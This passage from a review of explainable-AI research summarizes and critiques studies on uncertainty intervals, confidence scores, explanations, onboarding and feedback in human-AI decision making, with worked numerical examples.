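Ordinary LIME with 100 images would show only the two estimates in the first row, and the analyst would conclude that camouflage mattered more. The overlapping intervals show that the order is uncertain. With 16 times as many images, the intervals are a quarter as wide and the turret matters more. Developers can use the formula to calculate how much sampling they need for a given precision.

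Slack and colleagues checked their intervals against feature importances calculated from 10,000 altered versions of the input. When calculated from only 100 versions, BayesLIME's 95% intervals contained these values 91% to 97% of the time, and BayesSHAP's did so 88% to 98% of the time.

These figures show that the intervals account well for random sampling, but not that the explanations are right. With enough sampling, an interval shrinks to almost nothing even if a linear formula describes the model badly. BayesLIME estimates that mismatch separately, so a designer who shows only the intervals leaves that estimate out. The intervals also don't cover uncertainty in the model's own predictions. If the classifier were given a new camouflage pattern, its explanation could have very narrow intervals even though its label was little better than a guess.

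*Calibrated explanations* (Lofstrom, Lofstrom and colleagues, 2023) attaches intervals to both the prediction and the explanation. For a used car, the output might be an 80% probability that it is worth more than $15,000, with an interval from 72% to 86%. The explanation might attribute 15 points of that probability to "mileage under 40,000", with an interval from 8 to 21. A user could see that the mileage probably raised the estimate but that the size of its effect is unclear. The evaluation used 25 benchmark datasets, which can show whether the output is stable but not whether people make better decisions with it.

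### Where uncertainty enters

*A Taxonomy for Uncertainty-Aware Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2025) divides the uncertainty in AI-assisted decisions into four sources. The researchers call the taxonomy preliminary because they had completed three of five planned rounds of work. *Understanding Uncertainties in Explainable AI* (Förster, Hagn and colleagues, 2026), a literature review by a largely overlapping group, uses the same four sources and includes these medical examples.

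| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Data | Faulty sensors, or too few training cases from some groups of patients |
| Model | A type of model that does not suit clinical data |
| Explanation method | LIME or SHAP gives the same patient's features different scores on each run |
| User | A clinician has little training in reading explanations for an unfamiliar diagnosis |

The reviewers included 92 papers, 52 from a screening of 923 and another 40 found by following citations. They found that most deal with one source of uncertainty at a time, with little work on how the sources affect one another. Their search may have missed some work on combinations, since it used separate terms for each source and covered a limited set of libraries and venues. But the methods described above have the same gap. For example, BayesLIME deals with uncertainty from the explanation method, while CLUE explains a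 model's uncertainty without estimating how reliable that explanation is.

Combinations matter because a later step can hide uncertainty from an earlier one. Suppose a patient's blood test is missing and the software fills in the average value. The model uses this value as if it had been measured, and BayesLIME reports that the blood test raised the patient's risk by 10 points, give or take 1. The interval correctly describes the model, but a doctor would see a precise figure for the effect of a missing test.

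The review describes a similar problem that arises when a model extrapolates beyond its training data. The feature attributions may then accurately describe how the model works but still mislead a doctor about the disease. To warn the doctor, a system would have to connect the prediction's uncertainty to the explanation. The review also found little evidence on how any of these kinds of uncertainty affect users' trust, reliance and decisions.

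### Tests with users

Antorán and colleagues tested CLUE by surveying graduate students in machine learning, with ten students for each version of the survey. Students saw one case that a model was uncertain about and one that it was certain about, then predicted whether it would be certain about a third. The cases came from datasets on academic performance and re-arrest. The versions differed only in how the certain case was obtained.

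| Source of the certain case | All answers correct | When the model was certain | When the model was uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLUE | 82.2% | 71.0% | 96.3% |
| Chosen by a person | 62.2% | 38.0% | 92.5% |
| Chosen at random | 61.7% | 31.0% | 100% |
| Direct adjustment of the features | 52.8% | 20.9% | 92.5% |

CLUE's advantage came almost entirely from cases where the model was certain. Students in the other groups usually answered "uncertain" regardless of the case, so they rarely missed an uncertain case but often mistook certain ones for uncertain. The researchers report very low p-values, but acknowledge that their statistical test assumes answers within a group are independent, which may not be true.

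In a smaller study with handwritten digits, five students who saw CLUE's explanations predicted the model's uncertainty correctly 88% of the time, compared with 67% for five who did not. The researchers had removed dashed sevens and closed-top fours from the training data, so the model had clear weaknesses to discover.

Both studies suggest that CLUE helps people learn where a model is uncertain, which could help a developer decide what data to collect. The students did not have to decide when to follow the model, so the studies did not test whether CLUE helps with that decision. A doctor whose system already displays its uncertainty does not need to predict it, but CLUE's explanation would help if, for instance, the doctor recognized the unusual feature as a recording error.

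Slack and colleagues' study with 31 students and researchers provides even less evidence about decisions. They hid the parts of handwritten digits that LIME or BayesLIME had marked as most important and asked people to name the digits. People made more errors when the parts marked by BayesLIME were hidden (30.7%, compared with 25.7% for LIME), which suggests that BayesLIME had found more informative parts of the images. But the participants saw only the masked digits, so the study does not show whether intervals help people use an explanation.

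Newen, Bodemer and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, measured 196 people's trust in classifiers of handwritten digits. All participants saw accuracy figures, and about half also saw a map of the whole dataset that marked where two classifiers were certain or uncertain, with examples of each. Those who saw the map gave the classifier with fewer uncertain data points a trust rating 0.6 points higher on a six-point scale.

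The researchers conclude that the map supports trust calibration, but since the two classifiers had the same stated accuracy, participants may simply have preferred the one that looked more confident. The preferred classifier was also uncertain about badly written digits, as one would hope, while the other was uncertain about clear ones. The study cannot separate the effects of these two differences.

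People who saw the map were no more satisfied with the explanation than those who saw only accuracy figures, and their ratings of trust in it did not differ significantly. The paper reports that they mistrusted it significantly more, but the p-value was 0.070, above the researchers' threshold of 0.05. Participants rated whole classifiers and never had to accept or reject individual outputs, so the study did not measure reliance.

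## Workflow, training and repeated use

Accurate explanations and uncertainty estimates may not change a user's decision. People in a hurry may skip them. Others may accept recommendations out of habit, or notice that an output is uncertain but not know how to respond. Designers have therefore also tried to change the steps people follow to reach a decision and what they learn before and after it.

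### Five design principles

In a project on prescription screening, 16 medical practitioners from UK oncology departments thought aloud as they worked with a mock-up of an AI tool. For each of ten patients, the tool recommended confirming or rejecting a prescription and explained why. Some of its recommendations were wrong. The researchers looked for errors in trust, such as agreeing or disagreeing with the tool without much thought, and then asked eight other practitioners to help design remedies. This work produced five principles. The table illustrates each with an invented feature of such a tool.

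| Principle | Possible feature |
|---|---|
| Design for engagement | The practitioner can change a test result and see whether the recommendation changes |
| Challenge habitual actions | The "confirm" and "reject" buttons swap places from case to case |
| Guide attention | The drug interaction that most influenced the recommendation appears at the top, in bold |
| Add friction | "Confirm" stays inactive until the practitioner opens the explanation |
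| Support training and learning | New users practice on cases that include some of the tool's mistakes, and see the right answer after each |

These principles are proposals, and the project did not test whether such features change decisions. Some could backfire. For example, buttons that swap places might interrupt a habit, but they might also make a tired pharmacist click the wrong one.

Friction can also waste time even when it prevents errors. Suppose, as in the earlier maze example, that accepting every answer loses the user 2 minutes per maze on average, while checking each answer takes 4 minutes in total. A system that forces the user to check prevents the errors but wastes a net 2 minutes per maze. Forced checking makes sense only if a mistake does more harm than the user takes into account, for example because a patient bears the harm.

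### Deciding before seeing the advice

A cognitive forcing function is a step that interrupts quick, intuitive judgment and makes the user think. Buçinca and colleagues (2021) applied the idea to AI advice by delaying it, showing it only on request, or having users enter their own answer before seeing it and a final answer afterward. In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) call this last version a two-step setup, and they call showing the advice immediately a one-step setup. They report that Buçinca and colleagues found that deciding first reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but that people also reported less trust in the system. They also cite a study in which veterinary radiologists who decided first were less likely to agree with the AI.

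*Engaging with AI* (Chen, Luo and Sra, 2025) tested several ways to make people think harder about AI advice. The 108 participants answered 20 questions about planning meals for people with diabetes. They answered each question first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and finally with one of six aids.

People changed many of their answers after seeing the AI's. When the AI was wrong, they abandoned 94 of their 203 correct answers (46%). When it was right, they corrected only 200 of their 481 wrong ones (42%). Their overall accuracy rose from 64.6% to 67.5%, still below the AI's 77.5%.

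Four of the six aids mainly supplied information: a written explanation, a visual explanation, the AI's and the user's confidence levels, or a chart of their performance so far. The other two required more effort from users, who were asked for feedback or given questions about the AI's answer. Neither of these significantly improved accuracy, and the researchers suggest that the extra effort and scrutiny may even have lowered performance and trust.

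Confidence levels improved accuracy. The evidence on the other aids is inconsistent. According to the paper's abstract, written explanations and performance charts also improved accuracy, but among these other aids, the results section reports a significant gain only for visual explanations. Written explanations also made the system seem more complex, raising its average complexity rating from 5.1 to 5.8.

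With only 18 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. Participants saw the aids on their third look at the same question, when some might have improved anyway. Every participant decided alone first, so the experiment cannot show whether deciding first helps.

Spillner and colleagues did make that comparison, and their result contradicts the original finding. They asked people to imagine working in a university's student support office and to predict whether each of 15 students would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI gave the right prediction for 11 of the 15. About half of the 298 people who finished made their own prediction before seeing the AI's. About half of each group also saw the three facts about the student that best supported the AI's prediction.

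Deciding first increased overreliance. Participants who did so had about 1.6 times the one-step group's odds of accepting a wrong prediction, with or without explanations. They also took longer, averaging 16.4 minutes for the whole study compared with 13.8. Overall final accuracy was 73%, the same as the AI's.

The researchers had reason to expect the opposite, since people with nothing at stake might have kept their first answer. They suggest that participants who had already put effort into a case were more open to the AI's view. But the result is based on only four wrong predictions, the same four for every participant. The measure also counts any agreement with a wrong prediction as overreliance, even if the participant had reached the same wrong answer alone.

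The two setups also affected how much people said they trusted the system. With explanations, average trust was 3.34 out of 5 for people who decided first and 3.09 for those who did not. Without explanations, the ratings were nearly equal, at 3.20 and 3.25. An explanation that raises trust in one workflow may therefore not do so in another. Reported trust correlated only weakly (0.25) with how often people agreed with the AI.

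These experiments suggest that deciding first changes how much people rely on an AI, and that whether they rely on it more or less depends on the task. There is less evidence that it helps them choose the right cases in which to rely on the AI. In the re-arrest data that Guo and colleagues reanalyzed, people who decided first also came closer to the right amount of reliance but were slightly worse at telling cases apart.

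Spillner and colleagues suggest that systems might require users to give their own answer first only when the AI's confidence is low. In the worked example with 100 questions, the AI makes 16 of its 22 errors in the 40 cases where it is 60% confident. Requiring a first answer in only those cases would cover 73% of the errors and let users work quickly on the other 60. It would not address the six errors the AI makes with high confidence, and none of these studies tested it.

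### Teaching users where the system fails

Training adds no delay to individual decisions. Designers often include it in onboarding, the introduction users get before they start. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested different kinds of onboarding with 418 adults in the UK.

Participants judged 15 AI predictions about skin lesions. Each image came with a combined display of a melanoma score, a reliability score based on how well the image fitted the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that most influenced the prediction. For each prediction, participants rated their trust and estimated the AI's accuracy, and those with the most accurate estimates earned a bonus.

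The simplest onboarding contained no examples. Three other versions showed confident predictions, unconfident ones, or one of each. The fifth also explained that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction, even though the lesion was the same.

Telling people about this limitation had some effect on their ratings of individual predictions, mainly compared with the group that saw no examples. The researchers compared trust ratings with six measures of the AI's performance, and the difference between these two groups was significant for three of them. The researchers describe the effect as inconsistent. It did not appear in a general questionnaire about trust in the system after adjusting for participants' prior attitudes. Whether the examples were confident or unconfident made no detectable difference.

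The researchers conclude that the cases people happened to see mattered more than the onboarding, but their data support this less clearly than it seems. The set of cases explained 6.4% of the variation in trust ratings, and onboarding explained another 5.4%. The cases explained far more of the variation in the gap between trust and the AI's performance, about 31% on average. But most of the performance measures depended on the cases, so the gap would have varied between sets even if everyone had given identical ratings.

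Participants' trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. They never found out the correct diagnoses, so they had little to learn from. They also gave almost the same ratings for trust, trustworthiness and accuracy, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.93. A designer who asks users to rate all three may therefore be measuring a single opinion.

Limitations can also be specific to a case. In their income experiment, for example, Behzad and colleagues displayed the accuracy on similar people. They considered showing participants the decision tree behind this figure, or the path through it that applied to each person, but decided this would be too much information.

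A user who is told only that the AI is right about 60% of similar people learns that it is weak there, but not whether the problem is those people's age, their job or something else, so they can't judge whether it applies to this person. This may be one reason the accuracy figure did not help participants decide when to rely on the AI significantly better than a confidence score did. All participants had also practiced on ten cases beforehand, and people without that training might make less use of either figure.

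A user who understands the AI's uncertainty may still be unsure of the answer. Schäfer, Sipos and Müller-Birn (2025) addressed this situation in *The AI is uncertain, so am I. What now?* by adding guidance on what people and the AI are each good at. For the vehicle classifier, the guidance might be that the network recognizes familiar silhouettes well, but analysts know more about recent changes in camouflage. An analyst who is unsure about a vehicle with unusual camouflage would then have a reason to prefer their own judgment.

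In a preregistered experiment, uncertainty information alone improved neither joint performance nor users' understanding of the AI, compared with recommendations alone. When guidance accompanied the uncertainty information, participants were significantly better at relying on their own judgment when it was right, and joint performance improved to some extent. In exploratory analyses, performance was related to the difficulty and type of case, but not to participants' numeracy or familiarity with the format. This suggests that participants' main difficulty was knowing how to act on the uncertainty information, though these exploratory results need confirmation.

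### What feedback teaches

Users can also learn an AI's limits from its mistakes if they know about those mistakes. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested how much this learning depends on being told the right answer.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 difficult questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, each with two possible answers. They then discussed five of the questions with an assistant based on GPT-4.5, an older OpenAI model, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. After each conversation, participants could change their answer before learning which one was correct.

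This feedback quickly affected how often people followed the assistant when it disagreed with them. When the assistant was always wrong, the share who followed it fell from 56% in the first conversation to 35% in the fourth. When it was always right, the share rose from 80% to 95%.

The fifth conversation was about a question on which the participant had felt very unsure, and the assistant always took the opposite side. The assistant that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations still persuaded 61% of participants, although anyone judging it by its record would have rejected its answer. The researchers estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure they were.

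Participants had noticed the errors. On a seven-point scale of how often the assistant was wrong, they rated the always-wrong assistant 5.6 and the always-right one 3.0. But they could not tell why it was wrong, and rated honest mistakes and deliberate deception as about equally likely. The instructions had told everyone that the assistant might be wrong and that they should think critically. This warning did not prevent overreliance, but the experiment cannot show whether it helped, because every participant received it.

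A second experiment, with 128 students, left out the feedback, and the assistant's record made no significant difference to how persuasive it was. The researchers had expected people to notice other clues, such as contradictions in its arguments. Across the four experiments in the paper, people with feedback followed always-right assistants 67% of the time and always-wrong ones 21% of the time. Without feedback, always-right assistants persuaded people 38% of the time and always-wrong ones 48%.

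These assistants were trying to persuade, and few real systems are wrong every time. But occasional mistakes should be even harder to notice without feedback. What users do learn about a model may also stop being true when developers update it.

When feedback is slow or missing, people judge an AI by other signs. In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences With a Chest X-Ray AI Triage*, doctors said they gained confidence in an AI when its output matched their own reading of an X-ray or the radiologist's report. Briefings on the AI's measured accuracy also reassured some of them.

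A doctor can use a radiologist's report to check the AI's reading, but a match with the doctor's own reading is weaker evidence that the AI is right. Suppose each X-ray is either normal or abnormal, the doctor reads 70% of them correctly and the AI 78%, and their errors are unrelated. When the two agree, they are right 89% of the time. If they tend to make the same mistakes, agreement means less, and a doctor who trusts the AI more each time it agrees will also trust it more when both are wrong. The doctor also can't learn from agreement which reading to believe when the two differ, which is when the AI's advice could change the decision.

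### A week with an uncertain tool

In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) studied repeated use in real work. They gave a scheduling tool to gig drivers, who carry passengers or make deliveries through apps such as Uber and DoorDash. The tool recommended which hours to work and used past data to estimate the earnings. Fifty-one drivers in four US cities started the study, and 33 completed seven days of use.

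Each driver saw one of four displays. The first gave average earnings for each hour and for the week, and the second replaced the weekly figure with daily ones. The third added a range to the hourly and weekly averages, from a pessimistic figure (the 10th percentile of past earnings) to an optimistic one (the 90th percentile). The fourth showed the same ranges but used more cautious wording, describing what "a driver" would earn on average instead of what "you" would earn.

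Drivers who saw ranges started with more trust than those who saw only averages, at 4.18 out of 5 compared with 3.34. The researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by making the possible error visible. The cautious wording removed this advantage, with average trust of 3.37. By the end of the week, trust no longer differed significantly between the displays.

Experience with the tool affected trust during the week. Drivers trusted it more on days when they felt they had earned at least as much as it estimated. On those days they were also about 21 percentage points more likely to plan to keep or increase their use of it, even at the same level of trust. Reacting this way to a shortfall makes sense if the estimates are generally too high, but a single bad day is little evidence of that, because even an accurate average will be higher than actual earnings on many days. A range could help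 drivers see this, since it shows in advance how much their earnings may vary.

In interviews, however, some drivers read the ranges differently. Three of the four interviewees who had seen ranges liked them and paid more attention to the optimistic figure than to the average. One lost trust in the tool largely because he found it hard to imagine another driver earning as little as the pessimistic figure, although about one in ten past earnings figures would have been even lower.

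Drivers with daily figures or cautiously worded ranges reported the lowest trust during the week, yet they were about 27 percentage points more likely to keep relying on the tool than drivers who saw only hourly and weekly averages. The researchers suggest that these displays gave drivers more realistic expectations. But the researchers counted anyone who didn't complete the next day's survey as having stopped relying on the tool, so the difference may partly reflect who stayed in the study. The difference also doesn't show that the drivers who stayed made better decisions about when to work.

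First impressions may have had a lasting effect. Three of the seven drivers interviewed said that the first day or two had affected their willingness to follow the schedule for the rest of the study. Drivers who felt they had earned at least as much as estimated on the first day also gave higher trust ratings at the end (3.85 compared with 3.36), but the difference was not statistically significant. Freel et al. (2025) cite research suggesting a recency bias instead, in which later events affect trust more. They also report disagreement over whether serious errors damage trust more than minor ones or whether any noticeable error does similar harm.

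The drivers' tool gave no explanations, so it covered only half of the combined design. Interviews in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) describe repeated use of a tool that gave both explanations and uncertainty information. One participant felt a little more confident by the third use. Another found the AI's advice confusing at first but came to understand how it worked. This participant had still not learned when to doubt the tool, saying "I'm not skeptical at all" and seeing no risk of harm from it.

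## Experiments that combine explanations and confidence in decision support

Testing whether explanations and confidence scores work well together requires four groups of users. One sees only the AI's answer, one sees the answer with an explanation, one sees the answer with a confidence score, and one sees all three. Suppose users get 70% of cases right with the answer alone, 72% with an explanation and 75% with a confidence score. If the benefits simply add up, users who see both the explanation and the score will get 77% right. A result of 80% would mean that each makes the other more useful, which researchers call synergy or a positive interaction. A result of 75% would mean that the explanation adds nothing once users have the confidence score.

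Most experiments leave out at least one of these groups. They therefore answer different questions, and some results that seem to conflict do not.

### Levels of transparency

The idea of showing both explanations and confidence comes partly from research on agent transparency, which studies how well people can understand an automated system's intentions, reasoning and likely performance. *Designing Transparency for Effective Human-AI Collaboration* (Vössing, Kühl and colleagues, 2022) summarizes an account given by Chen and colleagues (2014) and taken up by Stowers and colleagues (2016), according to which a system should communicate its goals and proposed actions, the reasoning behind them, and the uncertainty about whether they will succeed. For example, a staffing program might propose six waiters for Saturday, give expected good weather as the reason, and warn that it has not taken a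 street festival into account.

If an experimenter adds these levels one at a time, everyone who sees the uncertainty also sees the reasoning, so the experiment can show the effect of adding uncertainty information to reasoning but not its effect alone. Vössing and colleagues separated the two by providing reasoning at one restaurant and uncertainty information at another, so neither had both.

The restaurants belonged to the same chain and used the same software to forecast hourly revenue. The researchers recorded three weeks of normal use, introduced a new feature at each restaurant, and recorded three more weeks. One feature let the manager look up the weather forecasts, past revenue and holidays that the AI had used. The other listed local events that the AI had not used.

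At the restaurant with the explanation feature, the rating of the AI's technical competence rose from 3.8 to 5.6, but the manager also changed more of the forecasts (63%, up from 35%). At the restaurant with the list of events, the rating of the AI's reliability fell from 3.8 to 3.0, while the manager changed about the same share of forecasts (51%, compared with 53% before). Vössing and colleagues report that transparency made the managers' adjustments more accurate.

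Two restaurants are too few to show how managers in general would react. The uncertainty feature also showed the manager events that could affect revenue, but didn't estimate how wrong the forecast might be. Information about those events would be useful even to someone who made forecasts without an AI. But the case does show that trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. A manager who understands what went into a forecast may trust it more and also be better able to correct it.

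### Confidence compared with explanations

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) tested AI confidence and explanations on the same task. In their first experiment, 72 people predicted whether individuals in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000. After 20 practice cases, each participant judged 40 individuals, first alone and then with the option of using the AI's prediction. Half of the participants saw the AI's confidence. The AI was right in 75% of cases, and participants alone were right in 65%.

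Participants who weren't shown the AI's confidence scores chose its prediction about equally often whether its confidence was high or low. Those who saw the scores chose it much more often when its confidence was above 80%. This happened even among participants who had to decide whether to use the prediction without seeing it. Confidence scores made trust vary from case to case, as the combined design requires.

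However, final accuracy did not improve. Participants were on average less accurate than the AI at every level of its confidence. Based on these averages alone, the best strategy was to follow the AI every time, so doubting its least confident predictions could not help. Cases that were hard for the AI were also hard for people. On easier cases, people and the AI already usually agreed, so greater trust in the AI changed few answers.

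In a second experiment, nine new people saw a SHAP chart instead of a confidence score. They chose the AI's prediction about as often at every level of the model's confidence, much like people who saw only the prediction. In principle, the chart could still have revealed uncertainty, because the bars for and against a high income nearly balance when the model is unsure.

Zhang and colleagues found no evidence that explanations helped to calibrate trust. However, only nine people saw explanations, which is too few to rule out a useful effect, so the evidence against explanations is much weaker than the evidence for confidence scores. The researchers also recruited this group separately and compared it with groups of nine from the first experiment. No participant saw a confidence score and an explanation together.

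### Explanations added to confidence scores

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help people who already see the AI's confidence. They had noticed that in eight earlier studies that seemed to show a benefit from explanations, the AI alone would have done better than the people it assisted. In Lai and Tan's study of hotel reviews, for example, people were 51% accurate alone and 75% with help, but the AI was 87% accurate. When an AI is so far ahead, a display can raise accuracy just by making people agree with it more often.

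Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. Participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. The study had 1,626 participants, and about 100 remained in each group for each task after screening.

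On beer reviews, people were 82% accurate alone, 89% accurate with the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% accurate when the system also highlighted the words behind its answer. The AI alone was 84% accurate, so people working with the AI were more accurate than either alone (complementary performance), with or without explanations. The other two tasks showed the same overall pattern, and explanations did not significantly improve accuracy over confidence scores on any of the three.

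This result combines two opposite effects. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Book reviews were an exception, perhaps because most people could recognize the AI's mistakes there without help.

The researchers also tried varying the explanation with the AI's confidence. The system explained only the most likely answer when confidence was above the median, but also explained the second most likely when confidence was lower. For a low-confidence review, it might highlight the most positive passage in one color and the most negative in another.

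The confidence threshold was well placed, since seven of the AI's eight mistakes in each set of 50 reviews were in the less confident half. People agreed with the AI less often on these reviews when they saw explanations for both answers, but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Explanations written or selected by an expert did not significantly improve accuracy either.

On beer reviews, explanations may have had little room to improve accuracy beyond what people achieved with confidence scores. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews about which it was more confident. If people followed it on those and judged the other 25 alone with their usual accuracy of 82%, they would get 24 + 20.5 = 44.5 of the 50 reviews right, or 89%, which matches the accuracy of people who saw confidence scores. This estimate is rough, because the reviews about which the AI was less confident may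 also have been harder than average for people. But it suggests that explanations could have raised accuracy further only by exposing errors that people had missed using the confidence scores and their own reading.

The LSAT questions left more room for improvement. The reanalysis by Guo and colleagues shows that people captured only a small part of the possible gain from combining their answers with the AI's. Bansal and colleagues had suggested that explanations failed to help because people relied too much on the AI. People did follow the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce this loss. A display that only made people more cautious would therefore have helped little.

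On beer reviews, 70% of participants who saw expert explanations adapted to the AI's confidence found its assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its answer and confidence. For LSAT questions, the figures were 63% and 45%. A developer who relied on user ratings would probably choose the explanations, although they did not produce significantly better answers.

### Better understanding without better decisions

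A later experiment tested whether explanations have benefits other than accuracy. Participants used census data adjusted for inflation to predict whether people earned more than $100,000. One group saw only the model's prediction. A second group also saw its confidence, and a third saw its confidence and its recall for each salary category (the share of people in that category the model classifies correctly). The fourth saw all of this plus two SHAP charts, one for the individual case and one for the model as a whole.

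The study probably had 112 participants. The methods section gives this number, and the breakdowns by age and gender both add up to it, but the published summary gives 120. Each participant completed 12 practice cases with feedback, then 16 test cases. The model was right on 75% of the test cases, and participants on their own were about as accurate.

With help, every group that saw confidence scores was significantly more accurate than the model, but the group that saw only predictions was not. Adding recall or explanations did not improve accuracy further. The researchers conclude that confidence scores were sufficient to improve accuracy.

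However, participants who would see recall or explanations were already more accurate before they saw the model's prediction, and their improvement after seeing it was not statistically significant. These initial differences could be due to chance, but participants made their unaided predictions after the practice cases, so they may also have learned from what each display had shown them. The explanation group also had to pass a short test on reading the charts, which may have selected more capable participants. Comparing only the final scores could therefore attribute to the display an advantage that its users already had.

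The benefits depended on whether the participant and the model were confident. In three of the four groups, accuracy rose significantly when the participant was unsure and the model was confident. When both were confident, accuracy fell significantly in the explanation group, perhaps because the explanations persuaded people to abandon good answers or because the display contained too much information. The analysis involved 16 comparisons, one for each group and combination of confidence levels. About one comparison in 20 will pass the usual significance threshold by chance, so a single significant result needs confirmation.

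Explanations had a clearer effect on understanding. Afterwards, participants answered nine questions about the model, including which feature had most influenced its prediction for a particular person. In the explanation group, 64% answered that question correctly, while nobody in the other groups did. This is unsurprising, because only the explanation group had seen charts of feature importance. But that group was also better than people who had seen only predictions at working out what the model would predict for a new person and what changes would alter a prediction, which the charts did not show directly.

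The same test asked participants to judge whether particular predictions were correct. The groups that knew more about how the model worked were not significantly better at this, yet spotting mistakes is the skill that matters most for deciding when to follow the model. Knowing how the model works may still help someone who has to audit it, explain a decision to a customer or decide whether to adopt it.

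More information also seems to have weakened the effect of confidence scores. People who saw only predictions and confidence said they relied on the model 19% more when it was confident than when it was not. This difference almost disappeared in the groups that also saw recall or explanations. The researchers suggest that the extra information let people consider more than the confidence score, but it may also have distracted them from it.

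The recall figures may even have misled people, because recall is easy to confuse with the accuracy of a model's predictions. Suppose that 100 people earn less than $100,000 and 100 earn more, and that the model recognizes 91 of the lower earners and 59 of the higher earners. It then predicts a low salary 132 times and is right 91 times (69%), and it predicts a high salary 68 times and is right 59 times (87%). Low recall for high earners is therefore a reason to doubt predictions of a low salary.

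Participants saw the 91% figure in this example, and the 59% is chosen to match the model's 75% accuracy in the experiment, where half of the people whose salaries it predicted had high salaries. Participants who saw recall seem to have drawn the wrong conclusion from it. When they were unsure and the model was confident, they switched to its low-salary predictions 89% of the time and to its high-salary predictions 41% of the time, compared with 60% and 57% for participants who saw only confidence.

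The researchers present this difference as a benefit of showing recall. But when people changed their answer, the new one was right 67% of the time in the group shown confidence alone and 58% of the time in the group shown recall. Few answers were changed, so this is weak evidence of harm, but it shows why designers should test whether users understand a statistic before displaying it.

### A confidence score added to explanations

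Bezzaoui, Stein and colleagues (2025) tested explanations with and without a confidence score in *Explainable AI for online disinformation detection*. Their 344 participants used a mock-up of an online discussion about new vaccine technologies, in which an AI had flagged two of the six comments as disinformation. One group saw only the warnings. Another could click to read why the AI had flagged each comment, and a third got a confidence score as well as the reasons.

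The confidence score made no significant difference to trust, usability, understanding or agreement with the warnings. The explanations had an effect that the researchers had not expected. Median agreement with the AI was 6 out of 7 among people who saw only warnings and 5 in both groups with explanations. Median trust was also lower in those groups, at 4.58 with explanations alone and 4.67 with explanations and the confidence score, compared with 5.17 for warnings alone.

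The paper is inconsistent about whether trust differed significantly between people who saw only warnings and people who saw explanations without a score. The difference is reported as significant in the text, but the p-value in the results table is 0.14 after correction for multiple comparisons. The test statistic in the same table, 2.71, corresponds to a corrected p-value of about 0.02, so the text is probably right and the p-value in the table is probably a mistake.

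Bezzaoui and colleagues did not measure whether participants judged the comments correctly, so they could not tell whether the explanations led to healthy skepticism or to disagreement with good warnings. The experiment included only two flagged comments, so it also could not show whether trust changed appropriately from case to case. Some participants may never have seen the score, because it appeared in a window they had to open.

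### A test with all four groups

Schauer and Schnurr (2025), in *Fostering Trustworthy Human-AI Collaboration through Explainable AI and Uncertainty Quantification*, compared four ways of presenting an AI's recommendation. Participants classified people's credit scores as poor, standard or good from six facts about each person, such as income, debts and occupation. Those who received help saw the AI's recommendation alone, with a SHAP chart, with a certainty score, or with both.

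According to Schauer and Schnurr's registered plan, the experiment was to have 600 participants, 150 in each group, and an AI that was about 71% accurate. Participants would classify cases alone, then with help, and then alone again. Finally, they could choose whether to hand the last six cases over to the AI. The second round without help would show whether people had learned anything they could use without the AI.

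In Schauer and Schnurr's experiment, only the combination of explanations and certainty scores significantly improved accuracy and trust, and it also had positive spillover effects. They conclude that combining the two has "synergistic value", which would make their study the strongest experimental support for the combined design.

A significant improvement from only the combined display does not by itself show synergy between explanations and certainty scores. Suppose explanations alone raise accuracy by 3 percentage points, certainty scores alone raise it by 3, and both together raise it by 6. If each estimate has a margin of error of 4 points, only the combination is significantly better than the AI's recommendation alone, even though its benefit is just the sum of the other two.

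A test of synergy has to ask whether the explanation helps more when people also see the certainty score:

(accuracy with both − accuracy with certainty score) − (accuracy with explanation − accuracy with recommendation alone)

In the example, this is (6 − 3) − (3 − 0) = 0. The estimate is also less precise than a comparison of two groups because it combines the random error of four groups. Its margin of error would be about 5.7 points instead of 4.

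Schauer and Schnurr chose their sample size to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 standard deviations between two groups, with a significance threshold of 0.1 instead of the more common 0.05. With the same sample, the interaction would have to be about 0.35 standard deviations to be as likely to be detected. The experiment was therefore better suited to showing that the combination helps than to showing that its parts reinforce each other.

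### Why the results differ

The table shows which displays each experiment included.

| Experiment | AI's answer alone | With explanation | With confidence | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, income | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bansal and colleagues, reviews and LSAT | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Salary prediction | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, with recall |
| Bezzaoui and colleagues, disinformation | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
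| Schauer and Schnurr, credit scores | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The two results that seem to disagree most sharply can both be true. Bansal and colleagues found no benefit from adding explanations to confidence scores, while Schauer and Schnurr found a significant benefit only from the combination. Suppose accuracy on the credit task is 60% with the recommendation alone, 64% with certainty scores and 65% with both. The 5-point gain from the combination could be significant while the 4-point gain from certainty scores falls just short. Explanations would then have added only 1 point to the certainty scores, which is compatible with what Bansal and colleagues found. The results would contradict each other only if the combination did clearly better than certainty scores alone.

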